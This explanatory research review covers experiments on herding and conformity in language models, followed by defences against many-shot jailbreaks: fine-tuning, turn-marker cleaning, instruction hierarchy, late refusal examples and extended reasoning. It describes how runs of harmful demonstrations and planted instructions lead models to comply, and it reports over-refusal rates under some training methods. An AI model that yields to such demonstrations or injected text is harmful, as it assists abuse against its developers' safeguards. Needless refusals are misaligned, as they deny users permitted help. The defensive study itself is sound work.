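In a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, 32 financial professionals in London traded an imaginary asset worth either 0 or 100. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated the experiment at the US Federal Reserve, replacing the traders with four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

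Each of eight traders has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Each sees the earlier trades and the current price, and can buy, sell or do nothing. The traders say in advance what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. A trader in a cascade makes the same trade with either signal, so cascades are easy to spot.

One version keeps the price at 50 throughout, which gives it the same structure as the restaurant model. Suppose purchases lead sales by two and the next trader has a bad signal. If everyone before her followed their own signals, the good signals still lead by one, so the asset is worth 70 on average. Buying at 50 has an expected profit of 20 and selling an expected loss of 20, so she should follow the crowd and buy. The models never herded, although herding was the better choice in 38% of their decisions.

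In the other versions, the price responds to trades. If it responds fully, it already reflects everything the crowd knows, and traders should always follow their own signals. If it responds too slowly, herding is sometimes profitable.

| Price | Followed own signal: people | Followed own signal: models | Same trade with either signal: people | Same trade with either signal: models | Herding optimal for models |
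|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds fully | 45.7% | 61.0% | 19.0% | 9.4% | never |
| Responds slowly | 50.9% | 97.4% | 12.0% | 0% | 36.6% |
| Fixed | | 99.65% | | 0% | 38.4% |

In a July 2025 draft covering only three of the models, Hansen and Lee reported that cascades made up 0 to 5% of model decisions. The final range is 0 to 9%, compared with about 20% for people.

All of the models' cascades went against the crowd. The models' explanations for their trades show why. In nearly two thirds of them, the model valued the asset from its own signal alone, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales, and a model decided to buy even with a bad signal because it still valued the asset at 30. It overlooked what the sales implied about other traders' signals. The models therefore resisted herding because they gave other traders'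 choices almost no weight, not because they carefully discounted those choices for copying.

This did not change when Hansen and Lee told models to act as a professional trader trained to maximise profits, and varying the value of the play money from nothing to a million pounds per unit had little effect. Telling the models outright when herding was the best choice did work. With a fixed price, they then herded in 44% of decisions, out of the 51% in which it was optimal. With a slowly responding price, they herded in 47% out of 82%, and their expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units. Even with this advice, they often declined to herd when they should have. Because the prompt gave them the result of the difficult reasoning, the experiment tests following advice more than learning from a crowd.

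Associations from pretraining were harder to override. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, a quarter of all decisions were the exact opposite of what the signals called for. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. Like the reversed labels on film reviews, the new colour meanings conflicted with what the models had learned, and defining them explicitly in the prompt did not always overcome this.

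### A market for songs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts for models the Music Lab experiment, in which separate groups of listeners made different songs popular. The study used 13 models to simulate 168,480 listeners, or agents, each with an invented background and favourite genres. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

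For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing anyone else's recommendations. In 16 other groups of 720 agents, the agents chose one after another and could see how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of these groups saw the songs in random order (weak influence), and the other eight saw the most recommended songs first (strong influence).

The researchers measured how far each song's share of the recommendations moved from its share among the independent agents. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

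divergence = sum over songs of p × log(p/q)

where p is a song's share when agents see the counts and q is its share when they don't. This is an average log likelihood ratio, so it measures how strongly a typical recommendation indicates that the agents could see the counts. Compared with the people in the original experiment, the models' average divergence was about nine times as high under weak influence and four times as high under strong influence.

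Those ratios exaggerate the difference in behaviour, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift. If two songs are equally popular among independent agents, a shift to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of 0.020, and a shift to 80% and 20% gives 0.193. The second shift is three times as large, but its divergence is more than nine times as high. The average difference in a song's share between parallel groups is a more direct measure, and models without a reasoning mode scored a little over twice as high on it as people.

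Models that reason before answering herded less than the others, which diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. It is hard to say how much of this is due to reasoning, because the reasoning models were also more capable in general. Across all 13 models, those that scored higher on a broad index of ability diverged less, especially under strong influence (a rank correlation of -0.85).

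Early choices had a lasting effect, as cascade theory predicts. In all 13 models, under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. Under weak influence, this held for 12 of the models but not for people.

People also corrected their early mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues split each group's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, and checked which half agreed better with independent judgement. Among people, the later half agreed better in 15 of 16 groups, and the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among models, agreement rose in some groups and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Either naive herding or a simple preference for popular songs could produce this pattern.

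The comparison with people is rough, because the original participants listened to music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics and always tried four. Nobody has yet run the agents' version with people. The limit of four may also have encouraged herding, because agents couldn't recommend a song they hadn't picked. When the researchers raised the limit to 12, divergence and unpredictability fell, but the main patterns remained.

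### Majorities, allies and group labels

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about 32% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, this fell to 5.5%. Researchers have since adapted the experiment for language models by listing other participants' answers in the prompt.

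In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built BenchForm, a test of 3,299 reasoning questions in which six scripted peers answer before the model. Their conformity rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly alone but wrongly after seeing the peers' answers. Llama 3 70B had a rate of 14.7% when the peers gave a wrong answer, 33.9% when they had first answered another question correctly, and 44.4% when they had first answered five correctly.

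Peers with a good record are better evidence, so the direction of this effect makes sense. The first correct answer added about 1.1 to the log-odds, and the next four added about 0.1 each. The weight of each further answer seems to decline steeply, though averaging over thousands of questions can exaggerate such a decline.

Llama 3 70B's conformity rate was highest, at 69.9%, when its peers answered the earlier questions wrongly and the last one correctly. The model often abandoned its own right answer to that last question. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, although the model was moving away from the group. With three such peers instead of six, the rate dropped to 32.6%. This result is better evidence about distrust than about the pull of a large majority.

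The drop is also hard to explain as careful use of the peers' records. The three replacement peers had answered the earlier questions correctly and now gave a wrong answer. A model that tracked each peer's record should have made more mistakes with the mixed group, because the reliable peers supported the wrong answer and the unreliable ones opposed it. Llama 3 70B apparently reacted to the group as a whole, and a large part of the drop came with the first dissenter. In Qwen2-72B, a single dissenter had the opposite effect and raised the rate from 30.0% to 39.9%.

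Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested the effect of dissent on 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw seven peers' answers to questions it had already answered correctly alone. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time, well below the rate for people. Having one correct peer among the seven made no difference on average (14.1%). The effect of further correct peers depended on model size.

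| Correct peers out of seven | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

Under naive counting, replacing a wrong peer with a correct one should always lower the log-odds of conformity by the same amount. In the smallest models, the first two replacements together lowered them by about 0.1 and the next two by about 2.2. In the largest models, the drops were about 0.5 and 2.7. Most of the drop came as the wrong answer lost its majority.

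Rational herding with unbounded signals doesn't fit well either, because under that model a lone dissenter should have a large effect. But this prediction depends on the dissenter having seen the earlier answers, and the prompts did not specify whether the peers could see one another's answers.

An example's influence depends partly on who the prompt says produced it, even when nothing supports the claim. Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and labelled its peers Blue or Green. The model adopted the peers' wrong answer 16.4% of the time when they were Blue and 4.2% when they were Green, although the labels meant nothing. In another test, the prompt called the peers either "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" systems, and the rates were 19.6% and 6.2% respectively.

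With some combinations of labels, a correct answer from one peer made models more likely to follow a wrong majority. Averaged over three kinds of grouping, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and 21.4% of the time when one member of the other group gave the right answer. A reader who distrusted the other group might ignore that answer, but she would count it as evidence against itself only if she thought that group was usually wrong. Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of the labels.

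The best evidence on current models comes from *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026). It tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled the gap 100 times with a word of its own. It then chose between fixed options 100 times alone and 100 times after seeing one, two, five or ten other participants all pick the word it chose less often.

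| Word that the participants picked | Average shift towards it with ten participants |
|---|---|
| One the model sometimes wrote itself | 49 percentage points |
| One it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 |
| One it never wrote, partly similar in meaning | 24 |
| One it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 |

For words that the models sometimes wrote themselves, a single participant produced a shift of 22 points, almost half the shift that ten participants produced. Going from five to ten participants changed the average by less than three points for every type of word. GPT-6 Sol conformed slightly less with ten than with five.

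Naive counting predicts a much larger effect. If one participant raised the chance of a word from 10% to 32%, five would raise it above 99%. The levelling-off looks more like the capped predictions, in which a few choices provide all the evidence a crowd can. But an average can also level off because some questions shift as far as they can while others don't shift at all. There is some evidence of this, since Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found a significant shift in only 38 of the 60 questions with a word close in meaning.

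### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how easily a model can use each kind of evidence. In the trading experiment, the prompt gives the accuracy of the private signal, so a model can work out a value of 70 or 30 in one step. To learn from the earlier trades, it has to reason about what other traders knew and how the price responded. In the song experiment, the crowd's opinion is a number next to each title, and an agent choosing among 48 titles has read none of the lyrics and has little other information.

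Matters of taste also lack a right answer that could keep a model from conforming. Most questions in the Asch-style tests do have one, and there conformity depended on how sure the model already was. Soffer and colleagues found that each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. The missing-word experiment shows a similar pattern in finer detail. Models shifted strongly towards words they sometimes wrote themselves, and not at all towards words that fitted the gap but largely changed the sentence's meaning. Both results fit the log-odds arithmetic, in which the same evidence can reverse a weak prior and leave a strong one apparently unchanged.

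Reasoning reduces conformity to a wrong majority, but it doesn't necessarily make a model rational. Claude 3.7 used its extended reasoning mode in the trading experiment and still never herded when herding would have been profitable. Soffer and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that step-by-step reasoning makes models less likely to accept a majority's answer when it is right. Reasoning seems to make models rely more on their own calculations, which helps only if those calculations are better than the crowd's.

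The experiments also measure different things. An Asch-style test records one decision, and the scripted peers never react to it. In the song market, every recommendation changes what later agents see, so even a slight preference for popular songs can build up over 720 turns. A model that rarely conforms in an Asch-style test could therefore still contribute to a runaway cascade.

### When Bayesian agents must herd

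Jain and Krishnamurthy designed agents that each pair a language model with a program that applies Bayes' rule. The language model reduces a private text to one of a few labels, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", and the program picks the action with the lowest expected loss. By the theorem mentioned earlier, a sequence of these agents herds, reaching a cascade in finite time with probability 1.

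The theorem assumes that there are finitely many labels, actions and possible states of the world, and that the agents know how often each label occurs in each state. Every decision is public. The texts and labels either stay private or pass only to a fixed number of the next agents, who then ignore the decisions that those labels led to.

The proof uses the martingale property described earlier, that the public belief does not rise or fall on average. A probability with this property must eventually settle. It can't settle while decisions still depend on private labels, because each new decision would move it by a noticeable amount. It must therefore settle in a cascade, where no label would change an agent's decision.

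When there are two states, labels are 80% accurate and both kinds of error are penalised equally, a cascade begins once the public belief in either state passes 80%. Jain and Krishnamurthy also had agents built on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model whose labels had this accuracy, judge whether a user was spreading hate speech. In one run the agents settled on the wrong verdict, though they initially gave it a probability of only 34%. With equal penalties, agents starting from that probability would settle on the wrong verdict about 5% of the time.

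These results describe the Bayesian program, for which the language model only supplies labels. With finitely many labels, the private signals are bounded, and Smith and Sørensen's theory allows permanent mistakes in that case. A language model that has to draw its own conclusions from a list of choices may behave differently. The models in the fixed-price trading experiment faced almost the same problem without a Bayesian program and kept following their own signals.

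### A model's own mistakes

Jain and Krishnamurthy point out that one model working through a long task can behave like a sequence of agents, because its prompt has limited room for earlier steps. In that case, the earlier choices in its prompt are its own. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this situation by giving models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that the models only had to carry out the steps. The models became more likely to make a mistake when the prompt contained their mistakes from previous turns.

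The researchers call this self-conditioning. Increasing a model's size alone did not reduce it, but having the model reason before answering did. The finding on size differs from the Asch-style tests, in which the largest models followed wrong peers least. A larger model is more likely to know the right answer, which helps it resist other participants, but it may also be better at continuing patterns in a text, including patterns of mistakes.

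In the log-odds arithmetic, previous mistakes are evidence that a careless worker is producing the text. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and each mistake in its context doubles the odds of another. The chance would be 7.5% after three mistakes and 56% after seven. Someone sets the number of demonstrations in advance, but here each mistake makes the run more likely to grow. Chance errors near the start could therefore determine how the whole task goes, as the first few tips do in a cascade.

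Self-conditioning is the closest of these effects to a run of compliant demonstrations, because in both cases the earlier replies appear as the assistant's own. In the other experiments, the model sees choices made by traders, listeners or peers. Still, mistakes on a long task are failures to perform the task, whereas a model is able to comply with a harmful request and post-training discourages it from doing so.

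None of these experiments included a harmful request, so they can't show whether any number of examples would override a refusal, or how many it would take. A majority's answer to a logic puzzle is some evidence that the answer is correct, whereas seeing seven assistants explain how to commit a fraud gives a model no evidence that the fraud is harmless. The closest parallel to a firm refusal is probably that the models hardly moved towards words far in meaning from their own favourite, even after ten participants had picked them. But ten is few compared with the 256 demonstrations in Anil and colleagues' tests, and 100 samples per question would not reveal a rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand.

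## What makes a trained disposition hold

In the log-odds arithmetic, a run of demonstrations overrides a refusal once the run's total weight exceeds the prior log-odds against compliance. A developer can therefore protect a refusal in five ways: strengthen the prior against compliance, reduce the weight of each demonstration, limit the total weight of a run, add evidence for refusing, or set a stricter condition for complying. The table applies each change to the case from the start of the report, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and a weight of 0.69 per demonstration.

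| Change | Illustration | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 |
| Stronger prior | Odds of 1 to 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Lower weight per example | 0.35 instead of 0.69 | 20 |
| Limit on total weight | No run adds more than 5 | Never (compliance levels off at 13%) |
| Contrary evidence | Five refusals, each cancelling one demonstration | 15 |
| Stricter rule for acting | Comply only above a probability of 99% | 17 |

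Only the limit works at every prompt length. The other changes postpone the crossover, which may be enough in practice because every model has a maximum prompt length. Developers could also lower that maximum, but Anil and colleagues consider this undesirable because it would make a model less useful.

### Strengthening the prior

The most direct remedy is to train a model on the prompts that cause the problem. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to prompts containing up to ten harmful demonstrations, then tested it on prompts containing up to 30. Harmful replies became less likely when the prompt contained no demonstrations, but adding demonstrations raised their probability about as fast as before. In the power law, the intercept rose and the exponent stayed the same.

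They then tried reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model. The model replied to prompts with up to ten demonstrations, and a scoring model penalised harmful replies. Again, only the intercept rose. Using such prompts for up to half of the training set made no real difference.

A higher intercept still delays the crossover, but the gain isn't secure, because other ways of weakening refusals can lower the intercept again.

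Safety instructions in the system prompt, the developer's standing message to the model, should also act on the prior. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a role instruction, which describes the model as a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, with a task instruction, which gives it the task of replying safely. They tested harmful requests in six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get round safety training, but none of the six was a run of examples. Without either instruction, 75.6% of Qwen3-8B's replies were safe. The role instruction raised this to 98.8% and the task instruction to 93.1%.

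The researchers then added three examples to each instruction, showing either answers to harmless questions or refusals of harmful ones. The table gives the change in the share of safe replies, in percentage points.

| Model | Role, harmless examples | Role, refusals | Task, harmless examples | Task, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | +4.3 | +3.9 | -1.9 | -3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | -1.9 | +4.7 | -10.7 |
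| Llama 2 7B | -0.4 | +2.2 | -9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 7B | +0.6 | +4.5 | -21.2 | -13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | -5.0 | -13.2 | -4.9 | -15.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role instructions by adding evidence of the same safe character, and weaken task instructions by drawing attention away from them. The evidence for the strengthening is thin. Their reported average gains of about two points leave out the thinking model, while their averages for task instructions include it. Over all five models, harmless examples changed the results for role instructions by +0.1 points and refusals by -0.9. Over all four test sets, the changes were -0.6 and -0.9.

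The weakening of task instructions is more convincing, at 3.0 and 4.0 points over the four test sets, but it varies a lot between models. It is also hard to attribute to the difference between a role and a task, because the study used only one wording of each instruction and both wordings tell the model to refuse harmful requests.

Simply adding up the evidence from examples can't explain why example refusals would make a safety instruction less effective. The attention account could explain it, since any added text might draw attention away from the instruction. But that account also predicts that more examples would weaken the instruction further, which the study didn't test because it used only three.

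Safety instructions also help some current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the instructions used on claude.ai improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. The card's table of contents lists tests of both kinds, but no separate test with long runs of demonstrations. Ordinary conversations are a poor substitute for such a test because the assistant's earlier replies are normally the model's own, so if the model has refused so far, the conversation contains examples of refusal.

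### Making each example count for less

Ackerman and Panickssery tested two remedies on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One was input cleaning, in which the company hosting the model removes the special markers for user and assistant turns from user input. Anyone who writes a series of demonstrations must then use invented markers, which post-training has not taught the model to associate with its own replies.

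The other remedy was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. Many contained a run in which an assistant answered harmful requests or insulted the user, followed by a final reply that broke the pattern. Half of these runs used the real markers and half used invented ones. The rest were ordinary conversations, to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and a few number-sequence puzzles, to preserve in-context learning.

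The table shows results for three sets of harmful requests and one set of insults. The intercept is the fitted logarithm of the NLL of an inappropriate reply after one demonstration, and the slope is the change in that logarithm each time the number of demonstrations doubles. A slope of zero means further demonstrations have no effect, and a positive slope means they make the inappropriate reply less likely.

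| Test set | Intercept, cleaning | Slope, cleaning | Intercept, fine-tuning | Slope, fine-tuning | Intercept, both | Slope, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 0.05 | -0.022 | 0.10 | -0.011 | 0.10 | -0.013 |
| Harmful 2 | 0.18 | -0.003 | 0.16 | +0.010 | 0.21 | +0.003 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.19 | -0.007 | 0.16 | +0.002 | 0.18 | +0.001 |
| Insults | 0.37 | -0.013 | 0.35 | +0.001 | 0.37 | +0.005 |

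Compared with the original model, cleaning alone made the slope significantly flatter on the three harmful sets but not on the insults. Fine-tuning flattened it more, and on three of the four sets the slope was no longer negative. Adding cleaning to fine-tuning had little further effect on the slope, but it raised the intercept on those same three sets.

A positive slope means that each example has a negative weight. The fine-tuned model apparently treats a long run of harmful answers as a sign that something is wrong with the conversation.

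The replies themselves improved too. After the longest runs that fit in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the following shares appropriate:

| Test set | Original model | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Cleaning was therefore enough for the harmful requests at these lengths, but the insults required fine-tuning. On the first harmful set, the fine-tuned model still had a clearly negative slope. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that it would take around 256 demonstrations to begin to succeed on that set, which would make the prompt about four times as long as the model could accept.

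These results seem to contradict those of Anil and colleagues, whose fine-tuning left the exponent unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented markers in their training data, without which the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. I suspect the length of the runs matters at least as much. Anil and colleagues trained on runs of up to ten demonstrations and tested runs three times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on runs of up to 49 harmful or 65 insulting demonstrations, and never tested more than 48. Their flat slopes may mean only that the model has learned how to respond to runs of a familiar length.

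They acknowledge that the slope could turn downwards in longer runs, but note that Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope even with hundreds of demonstrations. This is somewhat reassuring, though those slopes came from models without this training. To settle the question, researchers would need to train a model with a longer prompt limit on short runs and test it on much longer ones.

The benefit of cleaning may also be specific to small models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B is too weak to interpret the invented markers. When Anil and colleagues varied the markers on Claude 2.0, the slope hardly changed, and if anything the demonstrations became more effective.

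GPT-OSS-20B was barely affected by 128 harmful demonstrations, and successful training may be the reason. Dai and Patel speculate that OpenAI trained it to resist runs of such demonstrations.

### Weighing text by its source

In theory, the best protection is a limit on the total weight of the in-context examples. The single-author case has such a limit, because the reader counts a hundred replies from one author as one opinion.

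The counterpart for a language model is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in a prompt. The developer's system message comes first, then the user's messages, then material such as web pages and documents. Demonstrations that a user pastes in are user text, even if they contain "assistant" replies, and adding more of them doesn't give them more authority.

However, the model must be able to tell who wrote what. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) list several conditions for a model to behave safely when someone is trying to manipulate it. The first is that it can separate its prompt into components, including data and instructions of different priority. They add that their work does not address this condition.

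Ackerman and Panickssery tried marking text directly as the user's or the assistant's by adding vectors to the model's activations, a technique similar to activation steering. Weak vectors did not change the demonstrations' influence, and strong ones also disrupted ordinary learning from the prompt. The researchers then trained the model on puzzles that it could solve only by reading these marks. It learned to identify the assistant's words perfectly, but its refusals did not improve. Recognising the source of a passage and giving that passage less weight therefore seem to be separate skills.

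A different variant worked better. The researchers trained the model to predict some of the fake assistant's replies as well as the final, appropriate reply, hoping it would better distinguish the fake assistant from itself. The slopes became much flatter, but the researchers dropped the method because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour.

More evidence on whether models trust text according to its source comes from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as data. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave open models a main instruction and a block of data containing an unrelated second instruction, and told them not to follow anything in the data. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the planted instructions when limited to 100 tokens of reasoning, and about 75%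 when allowed 16,000.

Newer models are improving on such tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and its system card for Mythos 5.1 describes that model as its most robust so far on an external benchmark of this kind. But these results don't establish a limit on how much a long run of demonstrations can influence a model. Demonstrations show an assistant behaving a certain way without telling the model to do the same, so a model could learn to disobey every command in a document and still pick up the document's pattern of behaviour.

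### Refusals as contrary evidence

If evidence simply adds up, a few refusals should do little against a long run of compliant examples. Consistent with this, when Anil and colleagues placed refusal examples before a run of 205 harmful demonstrations, the share of harmful replies fell only from 61% to 54%, a change of -0.3 in log-odds. A written warning against manipulation lowered the share from 61% to 2%, a change of -4.3. But the warning appeared both before and after the run, so its position may explain much of the difference.

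Position matters for refusals. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed example of a refusal to prompts with 32 harmful demonstrations. They placed it before the demonstrations, in the middle of them, or after the user's final request. The next table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B with three predictions. The naive counting and rational herding predictions use Ban and Koren's unbounded case, and the forgetting prediction assumes that an example's weight shrinks by about 8% with each later example.

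| Position of the refusal | Harmful replies | Change in log-odds | Naive counting | Forgetting | Rational, unbounded signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | | | | |
| Before the run | 58.0% | -0.2 | -1.1 | -0.2 | 0.0 |
| Middle | 42.5% | -0.9 | -1.1 | -0.9 | -0.7 |
| End | 4.2% | -3.7 | -1.1 | -3.7 | -4.9 |

Naive counting without forgetting clearly fails to fit the results, because it gives the refusal the same weight at every position. Adding forgetting gives the best fit, but its two parameters were fitted to the first and last positions, so only the middle position tests it. The rational prediction comes fairly close with no parameters fitted to these data. On a second set of harmful requests, the changes were -0.3, -1.0 and -4.1, and both accounts fit these about as well.

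These results are changes in a rate over many requests, which may not match the change in log-odds on any one request. Also, only the refusal at the end came between the user's request and the reply, so recency may not fully explain its effect. The model's scores on ordinary questions barely changed, so it did not simply overlook the request.

A single late refusal kept harmful replies at or below about 4% in Llama and three other models as the run grew from 32 to 256 demonstrations. Both accounts predict this stability. Under rational herding, a longer run makes the refusal that ends it more surprising. With forgetting at 8% per example, a run of 32 already has 93% of the weight of an endless run. Telling the accounts apart would take much shorter runs, as in the test proposed earlier.

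The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the paper reports inconsistent results without the refusal. Its main comparison gives a harmful reply rate of 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B after 32 demonstrations, but in its account of longer runs the rate starts at 22.0% and reaches 39.5% later. The commercial models gave fewer harmful replies even without the refusal. With it, the rate fell from 10.2% to 4.5% in GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

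Chen and colleagues explain their results by treating the demonstrations as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. They recorded the model's activations for a fixed harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations. The activations moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests to the one typical of harmless requests. If this drift causes the compliance, the examples may change whether the model represents the request as harmful, rather than weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Strengthening that tendency would then help less than expected.

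The mathematics behind the explanation is less persuasive. The formula for the drift averages over the demonstrations instead of summing them, so it doesn't explain why more demonstrations should have a larger effect. It also doesn't account for their order, although the same refusal had about sixteen times as much effect at the end as at the beginning.

### Reasoning before answering

A model could also resist by changing how it acts on its beliefs. If it only demands more certainty before complying, it will still comply after enough additional examples, as the first table shows. A fixed rule, like the vegetarian's refusal to eat meat at the steakhouse, would hold however many examples the prompt contained. Reasoning before the reply might let a model recall and apply such a rule.

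Zaremba and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on arithmetic problems. Each prompt included an instruction to ignore a marked passage, which contained a long run of examples with wrong answers, such as 42 for every problem. More examples made the models more likely to copy the error. But for any number of examples, the error rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although OpenAI had not trained them to resist such examples.

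When the examples multiplied every correct answer by seven, a little reasoning made the error more common and further reasoning made it less common, apparently because the models needed some reasoning to follow the pattern and more to reject it.

The results were different for harmful requests. Runs of examples succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% on a reworded set, and longer reasoning did not clearly help with either. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since even human judges often disagree about whether a reply about a risky subject breaks the rules, while an arithmetic answer is either right or wrong.

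Ambiguity can't be the full explanation, because reasoning helped against some other attempts to obtain harmful replies. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a prohibited reply from o1-preview at its lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at its highest. A standard collection of jailbreaks also became less effective as reasoning increased.

Smaller open models benefit less from longer reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested 12 of them on plain harmful requests, without demonstrations, and found no clear gain. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests whether it had 100 tokens for reasoning or 16,000. In Wang and colleagues' study of safety instructions, the same model did worse in its thinking mode. With no safety instruction, 52.0% of its replies to jailbreaks were safe when thinking was on, compared with 75.6% when it was off.

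*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that the explanation may be that extra reasoning adds most robustness to models that are already robust. It hypothesises that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, because the model can then recognise them and follow its instructions. This fits the gap between o1 and the small open models, but not the gap between arithmetic and harmful requests within o1. Those two tasks also differed in that the arithmetic prompt stated the rule, while for harmful requests the models had to rely on what they remembered of OpenAI's policies.

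Longer reasoning takes more computation and can also contain more harmful content. Wu and colleagues also judged the reasoning text itself, and on harmful requests the share free of harmful content fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning got longer. A model may therefore refuse in its final reply after writing out much of what it was supposed to withhold. This matters mainly for services that show users the reasoning.

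### What resistance costs

The main objection to all of these remedies is that making a model resist harmful examples may also make it learn less from useful ones or start refusing harmless requests.

Neither problem appeared in the main checks after Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model learned to label strings of ones and zeros from up to 64 examples as well as the original model did. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, compared with the original's 7.85, a difference within the margin of error. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful.

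Fine-tuning did make the model's replies somewhat worse in long, friendly conversations. On conversations from a public chatbot site, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo had a similar preference. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model said anything inappropriate, but the fine-tuned one explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that more varied training data would reduce the difference.

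Chen and colleagues compared their late refusal with two published training methods, MTSA and MUSE, which aim to make models safer over several turns of conversation. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Remedy | Harmful replies after 32 demonstrations | Needless refusals | Score on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 9.0% | 78.1 |
| MTSA | 28.0% | | 74.8 |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 28.0% | 75.8 |
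| One late refusal | 4.2% | 9.2% | 77.8 |

MUSE tripled the rate of needless refusals, which partly supports the objection. But Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning reduced such refusals in the same Llama model, although on a different test. The effect on needless refusals seems to depend on the training data, and their data included many harmless conversations.

It is harder to tell whether resistance damages useful learning. Anil and colleagues found that after their targeted supervised training, harmless demonstrations no longer made harmless replies more likely. They conclude that the model had already learned those replies, so the examples could not improve them. A model that had stopped learning from examples would behave the same way, but this one still learned from harmful demonstrations, so their explanation is probably right.

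The string-labelling task is also an easy check because all its examples sit inside a single user message, like the number puzzles in Ackerman and Panickssery's training data. Their fine-tuning taught the model to depart from what an assistant had done earlier in the prompt, so any damage should be greatest where useful examples appear as earlier assistant replies. A company might, for instance, supply sample conversations to show a model how frankly to answer medical questions. The preference for the original model in long conversations could be a mild case of this damage.

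The objection is therefore a good reason to test for such losses, but those measured so far are too small to justify not training models to resist. Leaving a model more willing to help also has a drawback. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.
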